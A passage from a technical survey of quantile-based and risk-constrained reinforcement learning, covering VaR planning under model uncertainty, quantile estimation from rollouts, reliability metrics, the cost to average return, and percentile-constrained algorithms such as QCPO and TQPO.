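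Lobo and colleagues set β = α/S to get a guarantee at level α for a problem with $S$ states. For a policy that takes one fixed action in each state, the chance that the true model gives a lower average than the computed quantile is at most α/S in each state, so the chance that this happens in at least one state is at most α. If it happens in none, one step under the true model is worth at least the computed value in every state. Adding more steps can't lower the total, which approaches the policy's true value. The computed value is therefore a lower bound on the true value with confidence 1 − α.

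This is still a robust policy in disguise. Taking the quantile gives the same result as letting an adversary choose any probabilities whose average next value is no lower than that quantile. But this set depends on the values, so it restricts the adversary in the one direction that matters, and the algorithm never has to construct it. Lobo and colleagues compare the two kinds of set at the same level when data are plentiful. In at least one direction, a credible region is wider by a factor of

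$$\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\beta}}\;\Big/\;z_\beta$$

where the numerator is the square root of a chi-squared quantile. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5 for fifty, and it grows roughly as $\sqrt{S}$.

The new bound can also be very loose. Suppose an episode passes through 25 states, and the average reward from each is uncertain with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The errors partly cancel, so the 10th percentile of the total is 6.4 below its mean. Taking the 10th percentile in every state subtracts 32 from the mean, and using the level α/S, as the proof requires, subtracts 66. Lobo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it ignores correlations between states and actions. It also picks a single action in each state, so it can't hedge by randomising between treatments. They prove that the gap between their bound and the best attainable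 percentile shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of observations $N$ grows.

Choosing a different quantile level would not make the method exact in general. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* proves that, under mild conditions, step-by-step planning over the ordinary states is exact for only two summaries of the models, the worst case and the best case. It is also exact for the average if the environment draws new probabilities at every step, but not if one unknown model applies throughout. Exact methods for a percentile would need an augmented state or a direct search over policies.

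### What the tests found

Lobo and colleagues tested their method on a swimmer in a river with five states, an inventory problem with 30 states, and a pest-control problem with 50 states in two versions. They drew one collection of models from the posterior for training and another for testing. The table shows the 5th percentile of the average return across the test models:

| Method | River swim | Inventory | Pest control, small | Pest control |
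|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| VaR operator, normal approximation | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible region, reshaped | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, plain | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Average over models | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Set from Hoeffding's inequality | 50.8 | 0 | −8,640 | −9,164 |

The credible regions shown measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which worked at least as well as the alternative based on the largest difference. In river swim, the VaR operator's lead over them is far smaller than the margin of error, about 5. In the larger pest-control problem, the VaR operator does clearly better, with a loss 15% smaller than that of the best credible region. The simplest competitor, which Lobo and colleagues describe as maximising the average over the models, beat every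 cautious method in the inventory problem.

The advantage faded at less extreme levels. At the 15th percentile, the VaR operator still led in both pest-control problems. At the 30th, it did worse than maximising the average in river swim and in the larger pest-control problem, even though it was meant to raise the 30th percentile. The researchers suggest that the average is a better target when less robustness is needed. The loose bound may also contribute, because the method maximises the bound rather than the percentile itself.

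### Moving the level and spreading the weight

Caution about models hinders an agent that can still collect data, because the agent avoids the actions it knows least about and so never learns whether they are good. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the same kind of quantile in every state but changes its level during learning. A low level makes the agent pessimistic about uncertain actions, and a high one makes it optimistic. The algorithm starts with a low level, when a mistaken model could do the most damage, and raises it as data accumulate, especially for rarely tried actions.

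The adjustment shrinks automatically as $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 25 tries of an action that works half the time, the 10th and 90th percentiles of its success rate are roughly 0.37 and 0.63. After 2,500 tries, they are 0.49 and 0.51. Song and colleagues prove that the total regret, averaged over the prior, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of steps. Most optimistic algorithms explore most at the start, so the new schedule suits problems where early mistakes are harmful.

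With neural networks, designers often replace the posterior with an ensemble, a handful of models trained separately on the same data, and maximise the policy's $k$-th lowest average return across those models. Setting $k = 1$ gives the over-cautious worst-case objective. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that using the $k$-th lowest return puts all the weight on one model and discards the information from the others.

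An older alternative to the percentile is Chen and Bowling's "k-of-N" measure, described in the 2016 survey, which draws $N$ models and averages a policy's return over the $k$ worst, much like CVaR across models. They proved that measures which weight models by how well the policy does in them can be approximated efficiently if the weights never increase from the worst models to the best and, when transitions are uncertain, the number of steps is fixed. A percentile fails the condition on weights because it gives one level all the weight and the worse models none. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also replaces the percentile with a coherent measure across models, and combines it with a convex loss that can express aversion to chance within each model. The usual Bellman equations don't apply to this combination.

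*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the pessimism and maximises the average over the posterior, with a policy that can adapt to what it observes. In the two-machine example, if the factory has ten episodes, it can try the new machine once and go back to the old one if it returns 40. The factory then averages 90 per episode in three models and 67 in the other two. The percentile score is 67, just below the old machine's 70, but the average over the models rises from 70 to about 81. Adapting therefore removes much of the reason for caution when a mistake does little harm and is quickly visible, but not when the first mistake can kill a patient.

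### When the plausible models are all wrong

A 90% guarantee across models holds only if the posterior is right. Suppose an action has gone well in all 20 trials, and we want an upper limit on its disaster rate with 90% confidence. A designer whose prior treats every rate as equally likely gets a limit of about 10%. A designer whose prior is equivalent to 100 earlier observations with one disaster gets 1.9%. Both have the same data, but a low-percentile policy could reject the action under the first prior and rely on it under the second.

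More data resolves this kind of disagreement. After 2,000 successes in a row, the two limits are 0.115% and 0.110%. But a batch of records may not include the action at all, in which case its posterior is the same as the prior.

More data can't correct a prior that excludes the true model. If the chance of success depends on the season but every model treats it as constant, further observations only make the agent more confident in a wrong model. Ensembles have a similar weakness, since networks trained on the same records can make the same wrong predictions. Lobo and colleagues didn't test this risk in their experiments, because they drew the test models from the same posterior as the training models.

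The best reply is that the alternatives also rest on assumptions. Planning with a single estimated model amounts to giving that model probability 1, a stronger assumption than any spread-out posterior. Hoeffding's inequality needs no prior, but the sets it produced were so wide that the resulting inventory policy had a 5th percentile of 0, compared with 458 for the VaR operator. The Hoeffding method also assumes that the environment has the states the designer specified and that its probabilities are fixed.

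The 2016 survey also describes bounds by Fard and Pineau that hold even if the prior is wrong and that measure how well the prior agrees with the data. A designer can use them to decide whether to trust the posterior or the plain estimate. This work was mostly theoretical at the time of the survey. An easier check is to compute the policy under several defensible priors. If its low-percentile return changes greatly between them, the result reflects the prior more than the data.

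## How is the reliability of a trained policy measured?

A percentile estimated during planning or training depends on the model, prior or network that produced it. One can check it by freezing the policy, running it many times and sorting the returns. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of rollouts, the number of training runs and the test environment.

### Estimating a quantile from rollouts

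The usual estimate of the α-quantile from $n$ rollouts is the return at rank $\alpha n$, counting from the lowest. With 1,000 rollouts, the 100th lowest return estimates the 10th percentile. Its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}}{f(q)}$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of the returns at the quantile. The numerator is the standard error of the share of returns below $q$, which is about 0.95 percentage points here. Dividing by the density turns an error in the share into an error in the return. In a thin tail, even a small error in the share moves the estimate a long way. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error after 1,000 rollouts is 0.32 for the mean, 0.54 for the 10th percentile and 1.18 for the 1st.

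The density is hard to estimate, and policies with only a few possible returns, such as policy C, don't have one. An interval based on ranks doesn't need the density. The number of returns at or below the true 10th percentile follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 9.5, so it is between 81 and 118 about 95% of the time. The 10th percentile therefore lies between the 81st and the 119th lowest return with about 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. The rollouts must be independent, which *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ensures by resetting the simulator before every episode and drawing a new starting state and new noise.

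Policy C returns −1000 in 8% of episodes and 75 otherwise. In nearly half of tests with 1,000 rollouts, the 81st lowest return is −1000, so the interval for the 10th percentile runs from −1000 to 75. This width is appropriate because a failure rate of 8% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

### How many rollouts a guarantee needs

Often only a lower bound matters. The chance that all $n$ rollouts return more than the α-quantile is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the lowest return is a lower bound on that quantile with confidence

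$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

| Quantile | Rollouts needed for the lowest return to be a 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 29 |
| 5th percentile | 59 |
| 1st percentile | 299 |
| 0.1th percentile | 2,995 |

In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) give the same rule for the highest of $n$ measurements and call it Wilks' formula. Nuclear engineers have used it since the early 1990s. Blatman and colleagues warn that the ordinary quantile estimate is very imprecise with fewer than about 100 observations, especially below the 5th percentile.

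The bound is cautious, since the lowest of 59 returns lies on average at about the 1.7th percentile. With more rollouts, the bound can be a return further up from the lowest. For example, the 85th lowest of 1,000 returns is a 95% lower bound on the 10th percentile. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that such limits are often more extreme than necessary, because ranks are whole numbers.

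A guarantee about the 5th percentile does not rule out rarer disasters. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary device that has 2,500 equally likely operating conditions, a few of which violate a safety limit. A test of 90 random conditions, repeated 100 times, found no violation 45% of the time.

A tester who fixes the minimum acceptable return before the test can measure reliability by counting the rollouts that fall below it. GS and colleagues calculated how many rollouts are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The test needs 45 rollouts if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. The tester can therefore start with a small batch and continue only if the policy still has a chance of passing.

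Averages are harder to bound without assumptions about the distribution. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, a policy had an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound on its true average was −278. They used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the range of possible returns. The margin of about 300 implies a range of about 20,000. CVaR is also an average, so an unseen disaster could lower it by any amount. The usual interval for CVaR comes from the bootstrap, which draws returns from the sample with replacement, recomputes the CVaR, and repeats this many times. But resampling can't add a disaster that isn't in the sample.

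Distributional methods learn quantiles during training, but these don't replace rollouts. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) develops confidence intervals for these quantiles. The intervals cover the values the learning method would settle on with unlimited data, not the true quantiles.

### Variation in training and in use

Chan and colleagues measure variation across training runs, over time within a training run, and across rollouts of a fixed policy. For each, they measure dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (the severity of its lower tail).

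| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across time, within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes in score, within a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations, and CVaR of the drop from the best score so far |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across rollouts of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

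The interquartile range is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. Measuring changes in score, rather than the scores themselves, keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. The two risk metrics across time detect different problems. If successive scores are 60, 50, 40 and 30, the policy never loses more than 10 at once, but it ends 30 below its best.

A low-quantile objective is meant to improve risk across rollouts, but it does nothing to make training steadier or results more alike across seeds. It also only partly matches the measure Chan and colleagues use for risk across rollouts, CVaR, which ranks policies B and C in the opposite order to the 10th percentile. Measures of dispersion across rollouts can miss failures altogether. Policy A returns 0 in a fifth of episodes, yet its interquartile range is 0 because its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100.

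Chan and colleagues found that the algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable. They applied the metrics to five algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, had the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every metric during training, but both did relatively poorly on the metrics for final policies. On 60 Atari games, the Rainbow algorithm had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics.

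All these algorithms maximised the average return, so the results are not evidence for or against quantile objectives. The researchers tuned the robot-control algorithms for final performance, and tuning for reliability might have changed their ranking. With 30 rollouts per policy, the worst tenth contains only three returns, although averaging over many policies makes the comparison less noisy.

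### What later studies found

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used the metrics to study how reward design affects agents that defend simulated computer networks. Dense rewards penalise the agent at every step for each compromised machine, and sometimes for its own defensive actions. Sparse rewards come only in clear-cut situations, such as a step in which no machine is compromised. To compare agents trained on different rewards, the researchers counted compromised machines, including those the attacker took over and the defender recovered within the same step. They trained 25 policies for each setting and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes.

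In the simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, a sparse reward did best on both average and tail. With agents trained by PPO and a full set of defensive actions, it left an average of 2.0 machines compromised, and 2.2 in the worst 5% of cases. The figures for the most elaborate dense reward were 6.2 and 6.5. In MiniCAGE, which simulates a company network, the two criteria disagreed:

| Reward in MiniCAGE, PPO | Average compromised machines | Worst 5% of cases |
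|---|---|---|
| Sparse, for a secure network | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse, for a secure network, with a penalty if the main server is hit | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Standard dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In these PPO results from MiniCAGE, the sparse reward has the better average return, but the dense reward does better in the lower tail. The results therefore don't support Bates and colleagues' conclusion that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies.

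Their measure of consistency between runs is also weaker than Chan and colleagues' original. They subtract a mean from each run's score and divide by a standard deviation before taking the interquartile range. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same set of runs, as the formula suggests, doubling all the gaps between runs leaves the measure unchanged. The raw scores are more informative. In a 50-machine network where attacker and defender moved in random order, the 25 policies trained on the sparse reward for a secure network left 27 machines compromised on average, but the best policy left 0.94.

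The ranking of algorithms also depends on the task. *A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO was steadier than SAC while learning to control a four-legged robot, but SAC produced more consistent gaits once trained. PPO also arranged components on computer chips more consistently than a variant of DQN. *Neetyabhas* (2026) found that algorithms designed to account for uncertainty fluctuated more than the standard versions during training in a public-policy simulation.

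Combining metrics into one score can hide mistakes. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) ranks eight algorithms for epidemic control by adding their ranks on several metrics. In both experiments, the ranking by sudden drops in score is the exact reverse of the ranking by dispersion. Low dispersion during training normally goes with small drops, so one of the rankings is probably backwards. Adding the ranks makes these two metrics cancel out in the combined score.

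Researchers now also apply tail measures to language-model agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models collected and cleaned data records while the data source produced errors. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924. In the worst fifth of runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 with a lowest score of 0, while Haiku averaged 0.799 with a lowest score of 0.787. But GPT-5 reached 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku, so which model is more reliable depends on whether a score of 0.8 counts as a failure. Each model had only 50 runs across five tasks, so the worst fifth consists of ten runs.

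### Common errors

Pooling rollouts from different seeds mixes variation between episodes with variation between policies. Suppose 19 of 20 seeds produce policy B and the other produces a policy that always returns 10. If each policy has the same number of rollouts, 9.75% of all returns are below 70, so the pooled 10th percentile is still 70. Yet someone who deploys the twentieth policy gets 10 in every episode. Pooling also makes confidence intervals too narrow, because 1,000 rollouts from each of five policies are not 5,000 independent tests of the algorithm. It is better to compute the quantile separately for each policy and show how it varies between seeds. To estimate uncertainty about the algorithm, Chan and colleagues resample whole training runs rather than single scores.

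Most studies use too few seeds to establish how bad an unlucky training run can be. The formula for the lowest return also applies to seeds. The worst of five policies gives a 95% lower bound on only the 45th percentile of the policies that training might produce, and the worst of ten on only the 26th. A bound on the 10th percentile requires at least 29 seeds. Chan and colleagues' 30 runs on the robot tasks are enough, Bates and colleagues' 25 are nearly enough, and Luo and Delage's ten are too few.

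The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends robust statistics for comparisons with few seeds, including the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. This gives a steadier estimate of typical performance, but it discards the worst quarter of the runs. The textbook also suggests the performance profile, which is better for measuring reliability because it shows the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

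Reporting only the quantile used in training hides any other results that got worse as training raised it. Policy C has a good 10th-percentile return, but its 5th-percentile return is −1000. The scoring can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that their benchmark's original scorer gave an invented set of records 0.987, the same score as the correct set, so a high quantile of that score would not show that a policy is reliable.

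Using the same rollouts to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) and to report its performance makes the result look too good. Suppose that 20 checkpoints have the same true 10th percentile, their returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and each gets 100 test rollouts. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.2 too high on average. If the checkpoint were chosen by its mean return instead, the highest estimate of the mean would be only about 1.9 too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new rollouts removes the bias. Chan and colleagues avoided it by always testing the last checkpoint.

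Testing only in the training environment may be the most serious error. GS and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while keeping its safety violations within a budget. Their best policy failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes in the original environment. Adding noise to the robot's actions barely changed this rate, but adding random noise to its observations raised it to 39% at the lower of two noise levels and 67% at the higher. The very narrow interval around the original estimate did not reflect this sensitivity to observation noise.

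A shifted test helps only if the shift is severe enough. The same policy passed a test with supposedly adversarial disturbances of up to 0.06, failing in about 3% of episodes, but failed in 25% under uniform random noise at a nominal level of 0.05. Either the attack was weak or the two noise levels are not on the same scale. The researchers also trained only one seed per algorithm, so their bounds apply to those policies, not to the algorithms. They corrected for testing nine noise settings per policy by computing each bound at about 98.9% confidence, so that all nine hold together with 90% confidence.

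### A minimal report

Suppose someone claims that a policy has a 10th percentile of 75. The table shows what they should report, using policy C after 1,000 fresh rollouts, 83 of which failed:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −14 | −33 to 4 |
| Median | 75 | 75 to 75 |
| 10th percentile | 75 | −1000 to 75 |
| 5th percentile | −1000 | −1000 to −1000 |
| 1st percentile | −1000 | −1000 to −1000 |
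| CVaR at 0.1 | −817 | About −1000 to −640 |
| Lowest return | −1000 | None; it is a 95% lower bound on the 0.3th percentile |

The estimate of 75 is correct, but its interval shows how uncertain it is. The rows below it show what happens when the policy fails.

The report should also state how many training seeds were used, the 10th-percentile return of each policy, and how the tested policy was chosen. It should repeat the table for at least one shifted environment, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

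## How much average performance does a better low quantile cost?

A policy chosen for its 10th percentile can at best match the average return of the policy that maximises the average. The loss in average return varies widely, even in small examples. The seller with ten offers gives up 0.3 from an average price of 21.0 to raise the 10th percentile from 18 to 19. Choosing policy B over policy A lowers the average by 11.5 and raises the 10th percentile from 0 to 70. Choosing policy C over policy B lowers the average by a further 79.5 and raises the 10th percentile by only 5.

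### What a smaller spread is worth

If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their α-quantile is

$$q_\alpha = \mu + z_\alpha\,\sigma$$

where $z_\alpha$ is −1.28 at α = 0.1 and −2.33 at α = 0.01. Reducing σ by one unit therefore does as much for the 10th percentile as adding 1.28 units to the mean.

Suppose returns are normally distributed and the average-maximising policy has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so its 10th percentile is 74.4. A policy with a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 10 has a 10th percentile of 85.2, so giving up 2 in the mean raises the 10th percentile by 10.8. An agent that maximises the 10th percentile would reject a policy with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 14, because its 10th percentile is 72.1. Such an agent never gives up more than 1.28 times the reduction in standard deviation. Here that is at most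 25.6, for a policy whose return never varies. Policy C shows that there is no such limit for other distributions.

Improving a low quantile doesn't reduce average performance if the policies differ in spread but not in mean, as in the number-picking task, where every policy averages 0. Small changes to the average-maximising policy also tend to reduce the average very little, because it is flat at its peak, while the spread can fall in proportion to the change. Suppose returns are normally distributed and a change of size $h$ lowers the mean by $h^2$ and the standard deviation by $2h$. The 10th percentile is highest at $h = 1.28$, where it has risen by 1.64 and the mean has fallen by 1.64. Half that change gives three-quarters of the rise in the 10th percentile and a quarter of the fall in the mean.

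Improving a low quantile greatly reduces the average return when the options with the best average are also the riskiest and nothing offsets their risk. In Parmas and colleagues' investment problem, for instance, the safer policy earned just over a quarter less on average.

### QPPO against PPO

Jiang and colleagues compared PPO, which maximises the average, with QPPO, their policy-gradient method for quantiles, at the 0.1 level. In three inventory problems, a shop decides how much to reorder at each of 50 steps. It earns money from sales and pays for the goods it buys, the stock it holds and the sales it misses. Demand is uniformly distributed, follows a random path with sudden jumps, or rises and falls in a regular sawtooth pattern with noise. The researchers ran the trained agents for 1,000 test episodes:

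| Demand | 10th percentile, PPO | 10th percentile, QPPO | Average, PPO | Average, QPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105.93 | 109.45 | 131.55 | 130.81 |
| With jumps | 136.71 | 155.28 | 166.44 | 165.50 |
| Periodic | 142.40 | 148.56 | 160.49 | 158.81 |

QPPO's average was 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.0% lower, while its 10th percentile was 3%, 14% and 4% higher. The 10th percentile improved most for demand with jumps, where QPPO reduced the spread most. If the returns are roughly normal, the gap between the average and the 10th percentile implies that the standard deviation fell from about 23 to 8.

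With 1,000 episodes per agent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 for uniform demand and demand with jumps. The losses of 0.74 and 0.94 are therefore consistent with no loss. The loss of 1.68 for periodic demand is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. These standard errors don't include variation between the five training runs.

PPO's orders also swung sharply with demand, while QPPO's were steadier. Jiang and colleagues consider such variable orders hard to implement, and a shop might prefer QPPO's policy for that reason alone.

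In the investment problems, the agent divides its money among several assets over 100 steps and pays a fee whenever it buys. Assets with higher expected returns are more volatile. One version has a low-risk asset and two high-risk assets whose fluctuations can cancel completely. The other has five assets, and the agent can't remove all the risk.

PPO put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, while QPPO combined assets that tend to move in opposite directions. QPPO's average return was slightly lower than PPO's, but its 10th percentile was much higher, especially with five assets. PPO's 10th percentile fell during training. After some fine-tuning, both agents held nearly the portfolios that are optimal for their goals under the Markowitz model, a standard formula for balancing risk and return. QPPO's portfolio differed slightly, partly because the formula doesn't include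 the fees.

Hedging can raise a low quantile a lot while lowering the average only slightly. Suppose two assets have normally distributed gains with averages of 10 and 9, both with a standard deviation of 20, and their fluctuations cancel exactly. Putting all the money into the first asset gives an average gain of 10 and a 10th percentile of −15.6. Splitting the money equally gives a certain gain of 9.5, which lowers the average by 0.5 and raises the 10th percentile by about 25.

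### When the quantile method wins on both measures

Jiang and colleagues also compared QPPO with PPO on a supply chain with several stages, where the agent sets the orders for each stage. QPPO finished with a higher 10th percentile and a higher average. PPO's performance got worse late in training. They suggest that quantile optimisation may be the better approach to such problems.

PPO could have represented QPPO's policy, which had a higher average return than the policy PPO found, so PPO had not reached the highest average it could. Better tuning, or starting PPO from QPPO's policy, might have produced a higher average than either policy's. The result therefore doesn't mean that there is no trade-off between the average and the low quantile.

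The same reasoning applies to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), where an agent with a safety constraint earned more reward than an unconstrained one in the Push navigation task. A constraint only reduces the set of policies an agent can choose from, so the unconstrained agent can't have found the policy with the highest reward.

Poor optimisation can also make the loss in average return look too large, as when DEEP-BQRL collected less reward than PPO during training on the seller's problem. A measured difference in averages therefore depends on both the objectives and how close each algorithm came to its own optimum.

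### Weights and adjustable levels

Someone who finds the price too high can maximise a weighted sum of the two measures:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[G] + w\,q_\alpha(G)$$

For normal returns, including the mean is the same as choosing a higher quantile level. With $w = 0.5$ and α = 0.1, the weighted sum is $\mu - 0.64\sigma$, which is the 26th percentile. For other distributions, including the mean makes a difference. With equal weights, policy B scores 69.25 and policy C only 32, because the mean includes C's rare losses.

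A weighted sum of the average and a quantile is harder to train than the quantile alone, because QPO's gradient leaves out the density. The missing factor changes the size of the quantile's gradient relative to the average's, so $w$ does not weight the two as intended.

Another option is to train one policy that takes the risk level as an input, then choose the level after seeing how much each one lowers the average return. This avoids training a separate policy for every level, which is what Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues did with UCB-BQRL. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text generation, with CVaR as the risk measure.

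Robots can also change their risk level while running. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes two systems that do this. One adjusts its CVaR level according to the uncertainty in the lower tail of its predicted returns, and the other becomes more cautious near obstacles. Neither needs retraining, but both use a fixed rule to set the risk level from a few signals, which may not reflect hidden dangers. The paper's own method instead evaluates each action under a range of quantile weightings.

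Unlike the levels in exact quantile planning, these adjustments don't track the episode's remaining failure allowance. The agent may behave sensibly, but its setting doesn't correspond to a percentile of the whole return.

### A floor instead of a weight

The third approach is to maximise the average among policies whose low quantile is good enough:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G^\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_\alpha(G^\pi) \ge x$$

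A floor of 70 on the 10th percentile rules out policy A, and B is preferred to C because it has a higher average. Maximising the 10th percentile alone would select C.

A floor can also select policies that no weight would. Let policy D return 20 with probability 0.2 and 90 otherwise, so its average is 76 and its 10th percentile is 20. For every $w$, either A or B has a higher weighted sum than D. But with a floor of 20, D is the best of the three, because A's 10th percentile is below 20 and B averages only 68.5.

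A policy that is safer than the floor requires may give up average return unnecessarily. Policy B returns less than 70 in only 5% of episodes, although a 10th percentile of 70 allows almost 10%. If the agent randomly uses A in 30% of episodes and B in the rest, 9.5% of returns are below 70. The 10th percentile is still 70, but the average return rises from 68.5 to about 72.

Most research on such constraints separates the reward from a cost, such as the number of collisions. The agent maximises the average reward while keeping the total cost $C$ within a limit $d$ in most episodes:

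$$P(C > d) \le \varepsilon$$

High costs are bad, so the constraint applies to a high quantile of the cost. It holds exactly when the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of $C$ is at most $d$. If the reward doesn't include the cost, this version, like a pure quantile objective, ignores how bad the worst episodes are, so an episode with 1,000 collisions counts no more than one that just exceeds the limit.

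### A fine for breaking the limit

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turned this constraint into a fine λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm runs a batch of $N$ episodes and then makes two updates. Written for rewards instead of the costs they minimise, these are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta_\theta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(R_i - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C_i \ge d\}\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

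$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\hat p - \varepsilon)\big\}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of episodes that reach the limit. Every such episode loses λ from its return. If 30% of episodes reach the limit and only 10% may, the fine goes up. If fewer than 10% do, it comes down. The fine has to change more slowly than the policy. The algorithm doesn't need to estimate a quantile, because the limit is fixed and the probability of reaching it is an ordinary average.

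The final penalty, λ, also shows how much a slightly stricter failure limit would reduce average reward. If λ settles at 50, lowering the allowed failure rate from 2% to 1% reduces average reward by about 0.5.

Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin and certain technical conditions hold. They also give an actor-critic version, which learns a value estimate alongside the policy. This version adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out.

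In one of their tests, a buyer has up to 20 steps to purchase goods whose price doubles or halves at random, and waiting costs a little each time. The cost may reach 3 in at most 5% of episodes. The results come from 10,000 episodes per policy:

| Method | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, average only | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
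| Policy gradient, percentile limit | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, average only | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, percentile limit | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The policy gradient with the limit halved the 95th percentile but raised the average cost by 69%. Part of that increase was unnecessary, because the 95th percentile fell further below the limit of 3 than it had to. Chow and colleagues attribute similar slack in their CVaR results to the algorithm stopping at a local optimum.

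A percentile limit can make the worst cases worse. With the actor-critic agent, it lowered the 95th percentile of cost but raised the average of the worst 5% from 3.331 to 4.006. With a CVaR limit instead, the agent averaged a cost of 1.343 overall and 2.208 in the worst 5% of cases, both lower than with the percentile limit.

Their second problem was choosing advertisements in a simulator built from a large company's website data, and they tested only the CVaR limit on it. With the policy gradient, the limit raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 0.037 to 0.126 and cut the average number of clicks per user by 28%. With actor-critic, it raised the average of the worst 5% from 0 to 0.137 and cut average clicks by 56%.

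### Assigning the cost to single steps

The policy-gradient version learns slowly because it updates the policy only once per batch, and the buyer problem used 500,000 episodes. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to learn from individual steps. Their algorithm, QCPO, puts the quantile of the cost itself into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(q_{1-\varepsilon}(C) - d\big)$$

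To make the usual step-by-step policy gradient applicable, Jung and colleagues show that the quantile is approximately the average total cost if each step also carries an extra cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = (m-1)\,\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\, q_{1-\varepsilon}(s')\big]$$

The factor $m$ measures how likely the total cost is to land at the quantile after this step, compared with the average step. The extra cost is therefore positive for steps that tend to lead to totals near the quantile and negative for the others.

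Calculating $m$ requires the density of the cost in its upper tail. QCPO learns several quantiles with a neural network and fits a Weibull distribution, which can match a range of tail shapes, to the highest ones. The derivation also assumes that each action from a given state always leads to the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches an obstacle. The cost limit was 15 per 1,000-step episode. An agent that kept its average cost at 15 broke the limit in about 35% of episodes. QCPO kept this share close to the targets of 10% and 20%. WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of the cost and assumes that costs are normally distributed, missed its targets on the two harder tasks. On the easiest task, both methods met the targets, but QCPO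 earned more reward, which the researchers attribute to it using more of the allowed cost.

### Tilted quantile gradient updates

In December 2024, Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler algorithm called TQPO. It repeats three updates:

1. It calculates the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the cost in the latest batch and moves its running estimate $q$ part of the way towards it.
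2. It updates the policy with PPO, subtracting λ from the score of actions whose total cost is above $q$.
3. It raises λ if $q$ is above the limit $d$ and lowers it if $q$ is below.

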